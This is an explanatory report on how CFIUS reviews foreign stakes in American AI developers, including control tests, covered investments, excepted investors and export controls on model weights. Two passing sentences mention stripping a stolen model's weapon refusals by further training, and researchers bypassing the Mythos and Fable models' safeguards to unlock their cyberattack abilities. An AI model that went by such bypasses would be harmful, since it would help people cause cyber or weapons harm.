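# CFIUS Review and National Security Agreements for Foreign Investment in AI Companies

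## What CFIUS does and who the foreign investors in AI companies are

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that examines foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. It can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, or refer it to the President, who can block the deal or order the buyer to sell what it acquired. Its cases range from farmland and steel mills to software. AI companies come to its attention because training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of capital, and developers have raised some of it abroad, including from funds owned by foreign governments.

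### Model weights, and why a shareholder might matter

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI developer is the file containing its model weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers until the system gives useful answers, which can take months and a great deal of money. Copying them takes only storage and a connection. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and anyone who has it and enough suitable chips can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it, or train it further, for instance to remove its refusals to help with weapons.

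Owning shares does not give anyone the weights. A foreign shareholder could still affect their security, most directly through access. An investor may negotiate for technical briefings or a place in the boardroom, and may learn there how the company stores its models and which employees can reach them. Votes and board seats also bring influence over decisions such as the size of the security budget or the country in which the next data center goes up. (Which of these rights bring a small stake under review is a legal question with its own rules.)

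Leverage is harder to spot, because it need not appear in any shareholder agreement. A company that depends on an investor for its next round of money, its chips or its electricity has reason to listen to that investor, even if the investor's stake is small. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such a dependence on American partners in its stock-market filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) quotes the company's statement that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A foreign investor that also supplied computing power would have similar leverage.

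### The committee and where it came from

CFIUS has nine full members. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor take part without a vote. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or agricultural business.

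President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975. At first it essentially observed foreign investment, according to *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a survey of the committee's record by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025) traces the growth of its powers to particular scares. Japanese purchases of defense-related firms led Congress to write the review process into law in 1988 and give the president the power to block deals. In 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) tried to buy the commercial operations of six American ports, Congress established the committee itself in statute. Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in 2018 chiefly with Chinese state-directed investment in mind. The act extended review to some investments that give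 the foreign buyer no control, and to some purchases of land near ports and military sites.

### One filing, from start to finish

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund agrees to buy 2 percent of an American AI developer and the right to send an observer to board meetings. Unless the deal meets one of the tests for mandatory filing, the parties can close it without telling CFIUS. They still have a reason to file, because the committee can open a case on an unfiled deal at any time, even years after closing, but normally can't review a deal again once it has cleared it.

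The fund and the company would probably consider the short form first, called a declaration. It costs nothing to file, and CFIUS must answer within 30 days, according to its annual report for 2025. The agencies can clear the deal, ask the parties for the long form, or start a review of their own. They can also say they are unable to reach a conclusion, which leaves the parties free to close but without protection. Of the 140 declarations that Kirkland & Ellis counted in 2025, CFIUS cleared 92, asked for the long form in 36 cases and reached no conclusion in 11. The share it cleared fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025. The short form is risky for a startup trying to close a funding round quickly, because if CFIUS then asks for the long form, the process usually takes longer than if the parties had filed it at the outset.

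The long form, called a notice, starts a 45-day review. The Treasury runs the review with a second agency chosen for the case, and the Director of National Intelligence supplies a threat analysis. If the agencies need longer, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, as they did for 114 of the 207 notices in 2025. A deal that would give a foreign government control of the business also goes to investigation, unless the committee first finds that it will not harm national security. In extraordinary circumstances, the committee can extend the investigation by 15 days. If it refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide.

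Formally, that makes 120 days at most. Cases often run longer because parties that have not reached agreement with the committee by the deadline can withdraw and refile the notice, which restarts the clock. Parties did this with 51 notices in 2025, about a quarter of the total. The clock also stops when Congress fails to fund the government, and the funding lapses that affected the 2025 cases stopped it for more than 120 days in total. CFIUS still reported clearing 67 percent of all transactions within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting the days when the clock was stopped.

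Our fund's purchase can end in several ways. Most likely, CFIUS will clear it without conditions. The deal then has what the rules call a safe harbor, which means that neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen the case unless, for example, the parties gave materially false information. CFIUS can also clear the deal with conditions set out in a binding mitigation agreement, as it did for 15 notices in 2025, but a serious breach of that agreement removes the safe harbor. The parties may instead abandon the deal. This happened ten times in 2025, seven of them because CFIUS could not find conditions that would resolve its concerns or because the parties rejected the ones it proposed.

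Presidents rarely prohibit foreign investments. The Congressional Research Service counted nine orders up to May 2025, two of which the government did not enforce, and Kirkland & Ellis report two more since, both against Chinese-controlled buyers. None of the eleven concerned a developer of AI models, and the most frequent subject was semiconductors. If CFIUS has not cleared a deal, the president can order the buyer to sell years later. In one of the two recent orders, President Trump directed the Chinese company Suirui in 2025 to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of display technology that it had bought in 2020. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department has sued to enforce the order.

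### How the agencies judge risk

CFIUS reaches these outcomes by assessing what it calls threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the investor's intention and ability to harm American security. Vulnerability covers the aspects of the American business that an adversary could exploit. Consequence is the damage to national security that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited that vulnerability.

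For the 2 percent stake, the agencies would ask who directs the fund, what dealings it has with China's government or military, and whether it has passed technology on before. They would then ask whether a board observer at the developer can find out where the model weights are stored, and whether a few employees could copy them unnoticed. On consequence, a model that gives real help with cyberattacks would matter far more than one that sorts customer complaints. CFIUS publishes no formula for combining the parts, but each depends on the others. A badly guarded file matters less if the investor has neither the wish nor the means to reach it, so two funds can buy identical shares with identical rights and get different decisions.

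The President must meet a fairly low legal standard. He must find credible evidence that the foreign investor "might take action that threatens to impair national security", and that no other law gives adequate authority to deal with the danger. He does not have to show that the investor has done anything wrong. The committee also applies the condition about other laws, and clears a deal if another statute already addresses the problem.

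### Why the public record is thin

By law, CFIUS must keep confidential what the parties tell it, including the fact that they have filed. There are some exceptions, and the President must announce his decisions publicly. The parties can also disclose the information themselves. But most cases end without a presidential decision, and companies seldom have much to gain by describing the conditions they accepted. The committee's annual report gives totals but not the terms of individual agreements.

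Outsiders can therefore infer little from a lack of public information about a particular AI investment. The parties may have decided that they had no need to file, CFIUS may have cleared the deal in 30 days, or the company may be bound by a strict agreement that outsiders have not seen. Investors from the UAE filed 18 notices in 2025 and 61 over three years, more than those of any country except China and Japan, but outsiders cannot tell from these totals how many of the 61, if any, involved an AI developer.

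### Who holds what

Public information about foreign stakes in AI companies comes mostly from company announcements and the financial press. These usually give the total size of a funding round, but the amount each investor paid often stays private.

MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has the widest reach of any of these investors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that the idea for the fund arose in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that the fund aims to manage more than $100 billion in assets. MGX had already backed OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI when it became one of several co-leaders of a $30 billion funding round at Anthropic in February 2026, which gave it stakes in three direct rivals. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that covers the region, noted at the time that it was unclear whether any of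 these investments came with a board seat. Abu Dhabi's AI company G42 is also a partner with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia in Stargate UAE, a very large cluster of data centers. These ties could be a source of leverage, although nothing on the public record shows that MGX has tried to use it.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) put MGX's profit on its stake at $20 billion. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private round, so a gain of that size suggests that MGX held a few percent at most.

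Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, bought into Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, its $30 billion round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round later that year, according to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site. An announcement on the website of GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign fund, lists GIC among the co-leaders of the $65 billion round and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, among the significant participants, along with MGX. At a valuation of $965 billion, the entire round bought about 6.7 percent of Anthropic, which the three governments' funds shared with some two dozen other investors.

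Private foreign investment is easier to miss. In February, EnterpriseAM described the Qatari fund as the only known Middle Eastern backer of Anthropic before MGX invested. But Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property group Damac, had bought shares in 2024 when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its holding. According to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, he paid $50 million and valued the stake at about $3 billion after the listing. Reports differ on who the investor is, and *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (Rahman, 2026) lists Damac Properties itself among the early backers. A company can gain a foreign investor without seeking one, as in this sale, where the money went to FTX rather than Anthropic.

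The foreign investors now include a supplier. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) names TSMC Partners, an investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, among seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic stock alongside the public offering.

Kingdom Holding, the Saudi investment company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, took part in the $6 billion round xAI announced in December 2024, as did MGX and the Qatari fund. In February 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. These investors' xAI shares became SpaceX shares, and SpaceX went public in June, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Their stakes in xAI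 have thus become much smaller percentages of a company that also launches American military satellites.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is OpenAI's largest known foreign shareholder. It completed a purchase in December 2025 that it says raised its stake to about 11 percent, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion. No known foreign stake in Anthropic is close to that percentage. SoftBank is a private company from an allied country, which is relevant to the threat part of the test.

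Securities filings are a firmer source than press reports on voting power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on November 17, describes how votes are divided. A single special share gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no vote but generally convert into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Under this arrangement, no foreign fund can outvote the founders or choose most of the board, but the arrangement doesn't affect what an investor may learn or how much the company needs that investor.

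Prospectuses are less useful for identifying smaller shareholders. US securities rules require a company to name anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of its voting shares. Five percent of a $965 billion company is about $48 billion. The actual threshold is lower because the rule applies to each class separately, but a government fund can still own many billions of dollars of stock without reaching it. Anthropic published the terms of its largest investor agreements, including those with Amazon and Google, but the public may never learn what rights a fund with a 1 or 2 percent stake received.

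## Control, covered investment and passive stakes after the 2018 law

Those rights matter more than the size of the stake, because they decide whether CFIUS can review a small investment at all. Take again the foreign government's fund that wants to buy into an American AI developer, and suppose that it has four versions of the purchase in mind:

- (a) 2 percent of the shares, with the votes that go with them and no other rights
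- (b) 2 percent and an observer at board meetings
- (c) 2 percent and regular technical briefings
- (d) 26 percent and one director

### Who is a foreign person

CFIUS can review a business investment only if a foreign person makes it. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the rule that put most of FIRRMA into effect, defines a foreign person as a foreign national, foreign government or foreign entity, or any entity that one of these controls or could control. A company or fund formed under foreign law is a foreign entity if its principal place of business is abroad or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges, unless it can show that Americans ultimately own most of its equity.

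Setting up a Delaware company to hold the shares would not help our fund, because the fund would control that company and so make it a foreign person too. By contrast, an investment fund registered in the Cayman Islands but run by American managers in California is usually not foreign, because the rule places a fund's principal place of business where its general partner, the firm that manages it, directs its investments. But if the fund's most recent filing with another government authority gave a headquarters outside the United States, CFIUS will treat that location as its principal place of business unless the fund can show that it has since moved.

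### Control without a majority

The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a business, and sets no percentage threshold. A majority of the votes gives an investor control, but a dominant minority, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together can also do so. The regulation lists ten kinds of important matter, including the sale of major assets, the operating budget, significant contracts and the choice of senior managers. Two others are especially relevant to an AI developer: the company's policies on its nonpublic technical information, and the hiring and firing of employees with access to sensitive technology.

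A veto can give a foreign investor control of a business even if its stake is small. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company gains control by buying 9 percent of an American business together with vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. Those executives have good reason to keep the foreign company content, because the majority cannot remove them without its consent. In another example, a private equity fund gains control with 7 percent and the right to terminate significant contracts.

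A minority shareholder does not control a company merely because it can veto the sale of substantially all the company's assets, a voluntary bankruptcy filing, or contracts between the company and its majority owner. The right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage does not by itself amount to control either. These rights protect the value of the investor's holding without letting it run the business. An investor with a 13 percent stake, one of seven directors and only protections of this kind does not have control. CFIUS decides case by case whether other vetoes confer control.

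A foreign investor's promise not to use its power over a business can keep a purchase from being a control transaction only if the promise is permanent. In one of the Treasury's examples, a foreign company buys half of an American business and agrees not to vote its shares for ten years, and the purchase is still a control transaction. A purchase of 20 percent is not one if the buyer has signed an irrevocable agreement ruling out any control, and the buyer may keep a couple of the standard protections.

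CFIUS also considers investors together. If five foreign shareholders each own 10 percent of a company and an American owns the other half, the five control it if they financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block, but not if they are unrelated. CFIUS also looks at whether the same state backs several investors, and the regulation counts regional governments as well as national ones for this purpose. CFIUS could therefore analyze a fund owned by Abu Dhabi and another owned by Dubai together, even if each held only a small stake.

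Our fund would probably gain control with a 26 percent stake and a director. According to Baker McKenzie's *CFIUS Issues FAQ Related to Springing Rights and Mandatory Filings* (2023), a law firm's note on CFIUS guidance, a 25 percent voting interest would typically count as control on its own. That figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and control also depends on the other shareholders. At Anthropic, the co-founders can outvote everyone else on general matters, so a 26 percent holder would not be dominant. Whether it had control would depend on what else it had negotiated.

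### The gap that Congress closed

Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could review an investment in a business only if it could lead to foreign control. It could not have reviewed the stake of the investor with 13 percent and one of seven directors, even if that director read every technical report that came to the board. It also could not have reviewed our fund's purchase of 2 percent, even if the purchase came with an observer seat or technical briefings.

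The case for a wider law was that someone could learn enough to copy a technology without running the company that made it. Defense officials had warned that Chinese investors were getting close to new American technology through small stakes in startups. Such a stake shows that an investor had an opportunity to learn something, but not that any technology left the country. FIRRMA covers the opportunity itself. The Treasury Department explained in 2020 that CFIUS has jurisdiction once an investor in a sensitive business has a right to its technical information, regardless of whether or when the investor uses it.

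Congress left the definition of control unchanged. It added a separate category of noncontrolling investments, limited to businesses in certain sensitive fields, and reaffirmed that the United States was open to foreign investment. It also stated its view that CFIUS should not consider "issues of national interest absent a national security nexus", which was meant to keep the committee out of industrial policy.

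Investors objected to many details of the rules the Treasury proposed in 2019. Some argued that the threshold for control was too low and discouraged foreign investment. Others wanted an exemption for small deals, or asked whether access that existed only in theory should count. Several wrote that filing put foreign bidders at a disadvantage to Americans in auctions for companies. The Treasury did not change the rules on any of these points. In response to the request to exempt small deals, it said that CFIUS already considers the size of an investment when it assesses a case.

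That answer is persuasive for AI startups, where an early investor may invest very little and still be very close to the research. The complaint about auctions is harder to dismiss. The Treasury replied that the 30-day short form was itself an expedited review, but a seller with two equal offers will still prefer the one that needs no review. It is difficult to say how much investment the new category has deterred, because CFIUS's yearly totals of declarations and notices do not separate it from control deals, and investors who decide not to invest file nothing.

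### The covered-investment test

The regulation calls the new category "covered investment", and FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* reproduces the wording. The investor must be a foreign person, other than an "excepted investor" from one of four allied countries. The target must be a TID US business, which means one that deals in critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. (The letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data.) The investor must not already hold more than half the target's votes or have the right to appoint more than half its board. The investment, direct or indirect, must fall short of control and must give the foreign person at least one of these:

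- access to material nonpublic technical information that the business possesses
- membership of the board, an observer's seat on it, or the right to nominate someone to it
- involvement, other than through voting its shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, US citizens' sensitive personal data or the listed critical infrastructure

Whether an AI developer is a TID US business depends largely on export-control lists. In the example, the developer is assumed to qualify because it develops a critical technology, and the fund is assumed not to come from an excepted country.

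| What the fund buys | Before FIRRMA | Now |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 2 percent, no other rights | Outside review | Outside review |
| (b) 2 percent and an observer | Outside review | Covered investment |
| (c) 2 percent and technical briefings | Outside review | Covered investment, if the briefings contain the right kind of information |
| (d) 26 percent and a director | Probably a control transaction | Probably a control transaction, otherwise a covered investment |

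The observer seat is the simplest case because, under the regulation, it counts regardless of what the observer hears or whether the board ever discusses technology. A seat on the parent company's board also counts if the sensitive work takes place in a subsidiary.

Not every technical briefing contains "material nonpublic technical information." For a critical technology, the information must be outside the public domain and necessary to design, develop, test or produce that technology. Methods and processes can qualify, but figures on the company's financial performance do not. In one of the Treasury's examples, an investor has the right to be told when a company completes a prototype, without technical details, and that notice does not qualify. For our fund, a quarterly message that a new model has finished training probably would not qualify either, but an explanation of how the company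 trained it might.

The definition also covers information about the design, location and operation of critical infrastructure, but it has no branch for personal data. Suppose the developer were a TID US business only because it stored the health records of a few million users. The fund could then receive detailed briefings on model training, and those briefings would not make its 2 percent stake a covered investment, because no critical technology or listed infrastructure would be involved.

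Involvement in decisions is defined broadly and includes giving advice to the person who decides, or having the right to do so. The relevant decisions include those about research budgets, supply arrangements, strategic partnerships, and the storage and protection of critical technologies. In one example, a foreign investor's 4 percent stake is a covered investment because the investor has a right to be consulted before the company licenses a critical technology to others. If our fund gave up its observer but kept a right to comment on which foreign companies could license the model, CFIUS could still review the purchase. Voting its shares like any other shareholder would not count as involvement.

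A noncontrolling foreign stake in a TID US business is a covered investment if it comes with an observer seat, whatever its price or percentage. A 2 percent stake with a seat would qualify whether it cost about $19 billion, at a company valued at $965 billion, or $200,000, at a startup valued at $10 million.

In the version with 26 percent, the director makes the purchase a covered investment even if the fund lacks control because another shareholder is dominant. Control still matters because CFIUS can review a foreign takeover of any American business. If the fund does gain control, the committee has jurisdiction whether or not the developer is a TID US business.

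An investor can stay outside review by declining the three kinds of right above. A purchase of up to 10 percent of the votes is not a control transaction if the buyer's only purpose is passive investment. The buyer must have no control rights and none of those three kinds of right, and must do nothing inconsistent with being passive. Informal contact is harder to judge than a contract. An executive who hopes for more money in the next round might explain the company's training methods to a shareholder that has no right to the explanation. The shareholder would then have trouble claiming that it was passive, but CFIUS would first have to find out about the conversation.

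### Investing through a fund

A foreign government can also buy shares through an American venture capital fund. Limited partners supply most of the fund's money, and many sit on an advisory committee that handles matters such as conflicts of interest. This raises the question of whether a committee seat makes their indirect stake a covered investment.

eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* sets six conditions under which a foreign limited partner's seat on a fund's advisory committee does not make its indirect investment a covered investment. The general partner must manage the fund exclusively and must not be a foreign person. The committee must have no power over the fund's investment decisions or over the general partner's decisions about portfolio companies. The foreign partner must not be able to control the fund otherwise, for instance by dismissing the general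 partner or setting its pay. It must not obtain nonpublic technical information through the committee, and its investment must not give it any of the access, board or decision rights in the portfolio company.

An investment that misses one of the conditions does not automatically come under review, according to the Treasury Department, since CFIUS would still look at the facts. But a limited partner that bargains for more power can change the status of the whole fund. In one example, two limited partners hold 49 percent each and a general partner holds 2 percent. If the general partner makes the decisions alone, only it has control. If each limited partner can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three control the fund. If one of those limited partners is a foreign state-owned fund, the venture fund becomes a foreign person and everything it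 buys is a foreign investment.

A foreign limited partner's stake can also be reviewable when the fund's is not, if that partner alone receives a portfolio company's technical information. The Treasury Department's FAQ says that CFIUS often asks for the identity and ownership of limited partners, even if the fund has promised them confidentiality. The public does not have access to this information, so an AI company's list of investors may include a Californian venture firm but not the government whose money the firm invests.

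### Investors from four allied countries

The CFIUS list of excepted states contains Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Treasury Department's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?* gives their intelligence-sharing with the United States as the first reason for choosing them, along with ties between defense industries or, for New Zealand, defense cooperation. Each country must also have its own effective screening of foreign investments. Japan and France are also American allies but are not on the list. MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority, GIC, Temasek and SoftBank all come from countries that are not on it.

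Coming from a listed country is not enough for a company. The main conditions, which also apply to any parent company, are these:

- It was formed in a listed country or the United States and has its principal place of business in one of them.
- At least 75 percent of its directors, and of its board observers, are Americans or nationals of listed countries without another, unlisted nationality.
- Every foreign investor with 10 percent or more of it comes from a listed country.
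- Americans and investors from listed countries together own a majority of it, or at least 80 percent if its shares do not trade mainly on an exchange in one of these countries.

The Treasury had proposed stricter limits of 5 percent for single investors and 90 percent for private ownership, but relaxed both after investors complained. It refused to create a "trusted investor" status for funds with good records from other countries. A company also loses the exception if, for example, CFIUS has notified it in the past five years of a material breach of a mitigation agreement. If it stops meeting some of the main conditions within three years of closing a deal, it loses the exception for that deal retroactively.

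A Canadian pension fund that met all these conditions could buy 2 percent of our developer with an observer seat, and CFIUS would have no jurisdiction. CFIUS could still review the deal if the fund bought control. The exception does not extend to the investor's own shareholders. In one Treasury example, an excepted investor buys 4 percent of a TID US business, and one of the investor's shareholders, from an unlisted country, gets access to the business's technical information. That shareholder has made a covered investment. The British exception excludes the overseas territories and Crown dependencies, so registration in the Cayman Islands or Jersey does not help a fund qualify.

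### Convertible notes and deferred rights

Startups often raise money before they sell shares. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, promises shares at a later event, usually the next funding round, and normally pays no interest. Under the regulation, both are contingent equity interests. Buying one is an investment, but CFIUS does not always count the rights the holder will get on conversion. To decide whether to count them, it considers how soon conversion is likely, whether the investor can bring it about, and whether the size of the future stake and its rights are already predictable.

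If our fund buys a note that it can convert into a 26 percent stake in the developer at any time after six months, CFIUS may treat the fund as if it already held the shares. If conversion depends on a funding round at an unknown price, CFIUS will probably disregard the future shares until the round approaches. In both cases, CFIUS counts from the start any rights that take effect immediately, such as an observer seat granted in a side letter (a separate contract between the company and one investor).

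Blank Rome's *Is Your SAFE Transaction Safe from CFIUS?* (2025), a law firm's warning to startups, argues that experienced investors can often foresee what rights they will receive, because the terms of preferred stock differ little from one company to another. If CFIUS accepted this, many SAFEs would be less contingent than they appear. But the Treasury's explanation of its 2020 rule says that a contingent interest alone, without control or one of the three kinds of right, is not a covered transaction, which suggests that a plain SAFE is not covered. SAFEs with side letters, or with a funding round only weeks away, are harder to classify.

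Lawyers also tried structuring deals so that the investor would take passive shares immediately and get its board seat only once CFIUS had approved it. The Treasury Department rejected this as a way to postpone a mandatory filing. In its example, a company buys 25 percent of another on July 1 and defers its right to control until after the review. The deal still closed on July 1, so any mandatory filing was due by June 1. Baker McKenzie points out that the example concerns a controlling stake, which leaves some doubt about deferred rights in smaller stakes.

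### Loans

An ordinary loan from a foreign lender is not a covered transaction, even if the borrower pledges its assets as security. A foreign fund could lend an AI developer a billion dollars against its data centers, and the loan would not be subject to CFIUS review. A loan with features of ownership is treated differently. In one example, a foreign bank lends to a TID US business and receives dividends and the right to fill one of fifteen board seats, which makes the loan a covered investment.

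A foreign lender can become an owner if the borrower defaults. CFIUS accepts a filing about a loan once there is a significant possibility that the lender will obtain control of the business, or equity with one of the three kinds of right. A foreign bank that lends as part of a group is exempt if the group's American members must approve any action against the borrower, or if the foreign bank has no lead role and the contract prevents it from gaining control or any of those rights.

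### Non-voting shares, stock exchanges and later changes

Holding only non-voting shares does not by itself exempt an investor from CFIUS review. The covered-investment test requires equity but not voting rights, so a fund that holds only non-voting stock in a TID US business but sends an observer to its board has made a covered investment. Whether a purchase like TSMC Partners' non-voting stake in Anthropic comes under review depends on the rights that accompany it, which could include technical briefings under a separate contract.

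A purchase on a stock exchange is usually outside review because the seller cannot grant the buyer a board seat or a briefing. In the Treasury's example, a foreign company buys 7 percent of a TID US business on the open market as a passive investment. This purchase is neither a control transaction nor a covered investment. Anthropic's listing allowed any foreign fund to invest this way. Above 10 percent of the votes, the rule for passive holdings no longer applies, and the stake must be assessed for whether it brings control.

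An investor can also come under review years later without buying another share. If our fund holds its passive 2 percent and the developer later offers it an observer seat, the change in rights is itself a covered transaction. For new purchases, the effect of an earlier clearance depends on what CFIUS cleared:

- After a cleared covered investment, the fund can buy more shares without a new review as long as they bring neither control nor additional rights. A director in place of the observer would open the question again.
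- After CFIUS has cleared a direct purchase of control, the same owner can usually raise its stake to 100 percent without further review.

### Contracts without equity

Large computing contracts fall almost entirely outside CFIUS review. CFIUS reviews mergers, acquisitions, investments and a few similar arrangements, but not the purchase or sale of services. In Treasury's examples, a foreign company does not enter a control transaction by contracting to buy an American manufacturer's whole annual output of armored personnel carriers, or by obtaining a license to build the vehicles with the manufacturer's technology. By the same logic, a foreign state's data-center company could sign a ten-year contract to run our developer's models on servers in its own buildings, and CFIUS could not review the contract as long as no equity changed hands. The company might have far better physical access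 to the model weights than any shareholder with a board observer.

However, if the computing supplier also takes 1 percent of the developer and an observer seat, CFIUS can review that stake. It can also review a joint venture in which the American side contributes an existing business and the foreign side could gain control of it. The same is true of a long-term lease under which the foreign tenant makes substantially all the decisions about a business. Arrangements designed to evade review are also covered transactions. The Treasury gives the example of a foreign company that passes money to an American citizen, who buys the shares on its behalf.

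Even the outright sale of a technology can fall outside CFIUS review. In another example, a foreign company buys only an American firm's proprietary software. This is not a control transaction, because software without staff, customers or a brand is not a business. It would be a control transaction if the buyer also acquired the firm's customer lists, trademarks and domain names. Selling a foreign buyer a copy of a developer's model weights, but no shares or staff, would seem to be like the software-only sale. The Treasury refers questions about technology transfers to the export-control rules of the Commerce and State Departments.

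## Whether model weights are a critical technology and when filing is mandatory

Export-control rules also help determine whether an AI developer is a TID US business. CFIUS defines critical technologies by reference to lists that other agencies keep for other purposes, and has no list of its own. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) names the main groups: certain dual-use items (those with both civilian and military applications), defense articles, nuclear technologies, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies".

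For AI, the most important of these lists is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains for dual-use items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control. A listed item is a critical technology for CFIUS if those reasons include, for example, national security under an international export-control arrangement, or regional stability. Items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons do not count, nor do items without their own entry.

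When Commerce adds or removes an entry, CFIUS's reach changes too, without any action by Treasury. To protect parties from changes during a deal, Treasury decides whether filing is mandatory using the lists as they stood on the earliest of several dates, usually the day the parties signed. In one of its examples, a foreign company agrees to buy a 10 percent stake in an American manufacturer and receive two board seats, and before closing the government adds one of the manufacturer's products to the list of defense articles. The parties do not have to file, although CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. Kirkland & Ellis advises clients to settle the critical-technology question early in a deal.

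### The entry for model weights

Model weights had an entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for 22 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the entry in the last days of the Biden administration, along with new controls on advanced chips. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the entry as covering closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The license requirement applied to every country. Commerce's stated reason for the control was regional stability, which made the weights a critical technology for CFIUS.

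The rule also addressed foreign ownership. In guidance published with it, the Bureau suggested warning signs for American cloud providers that train an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then hand over the weights. Such a subsidiary can obtain a model without its parent investing in any AI developer.

According to a Government Accountability Office decision, the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, including its control on model weights.

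However, the announcement did not remove the entry from the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance in the meantime. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to determine whether the press release amounted to a rule. Even specialists sometimes treated the announcement as a repeal. For example, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes the rule as rescinded in May 2025.

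Commerce formally repealed the control on model weights in a rule issued on November 16, 2026, and published three days later. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mainly about chips. It requires a license to export advanced chips to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. It also extends license requirements to five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. The rule affects weights only by removing their entry, ECCN 4E091, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists among the deleted provisions.

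Without an entry on the export control list, the weights of an ordinary commercial model normally fall into EAR99, the residual category for unlisted items that are subject to export rules. A company can send EAR99 items to most countries without a license, but not to embargoed countries or blacklisted recipients, or for prohibited military uses. EAR99 items are not critical technologies.

### Whether Commerce could bring weights back

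Commerce can also impose controls by writing to a single company. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) connects the order to reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and accessed their full ability to write working cyberattacks. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce later withdrew the controls on both models after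 a review with the company.

Commerce based the letter partly on section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, which authorizes controls on emerging and foundational technologies. CFIUS's definition of critical technologies includes those controlled under that section, so the two models were arguably critical technologies while the letter was in force, even though they were not on any list.

There are good reasons to doubt that the letter would have held up in court. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology and did not identify the controlled items for which these models were necessary. Commerce also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries to justify a worldwide license requirement. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

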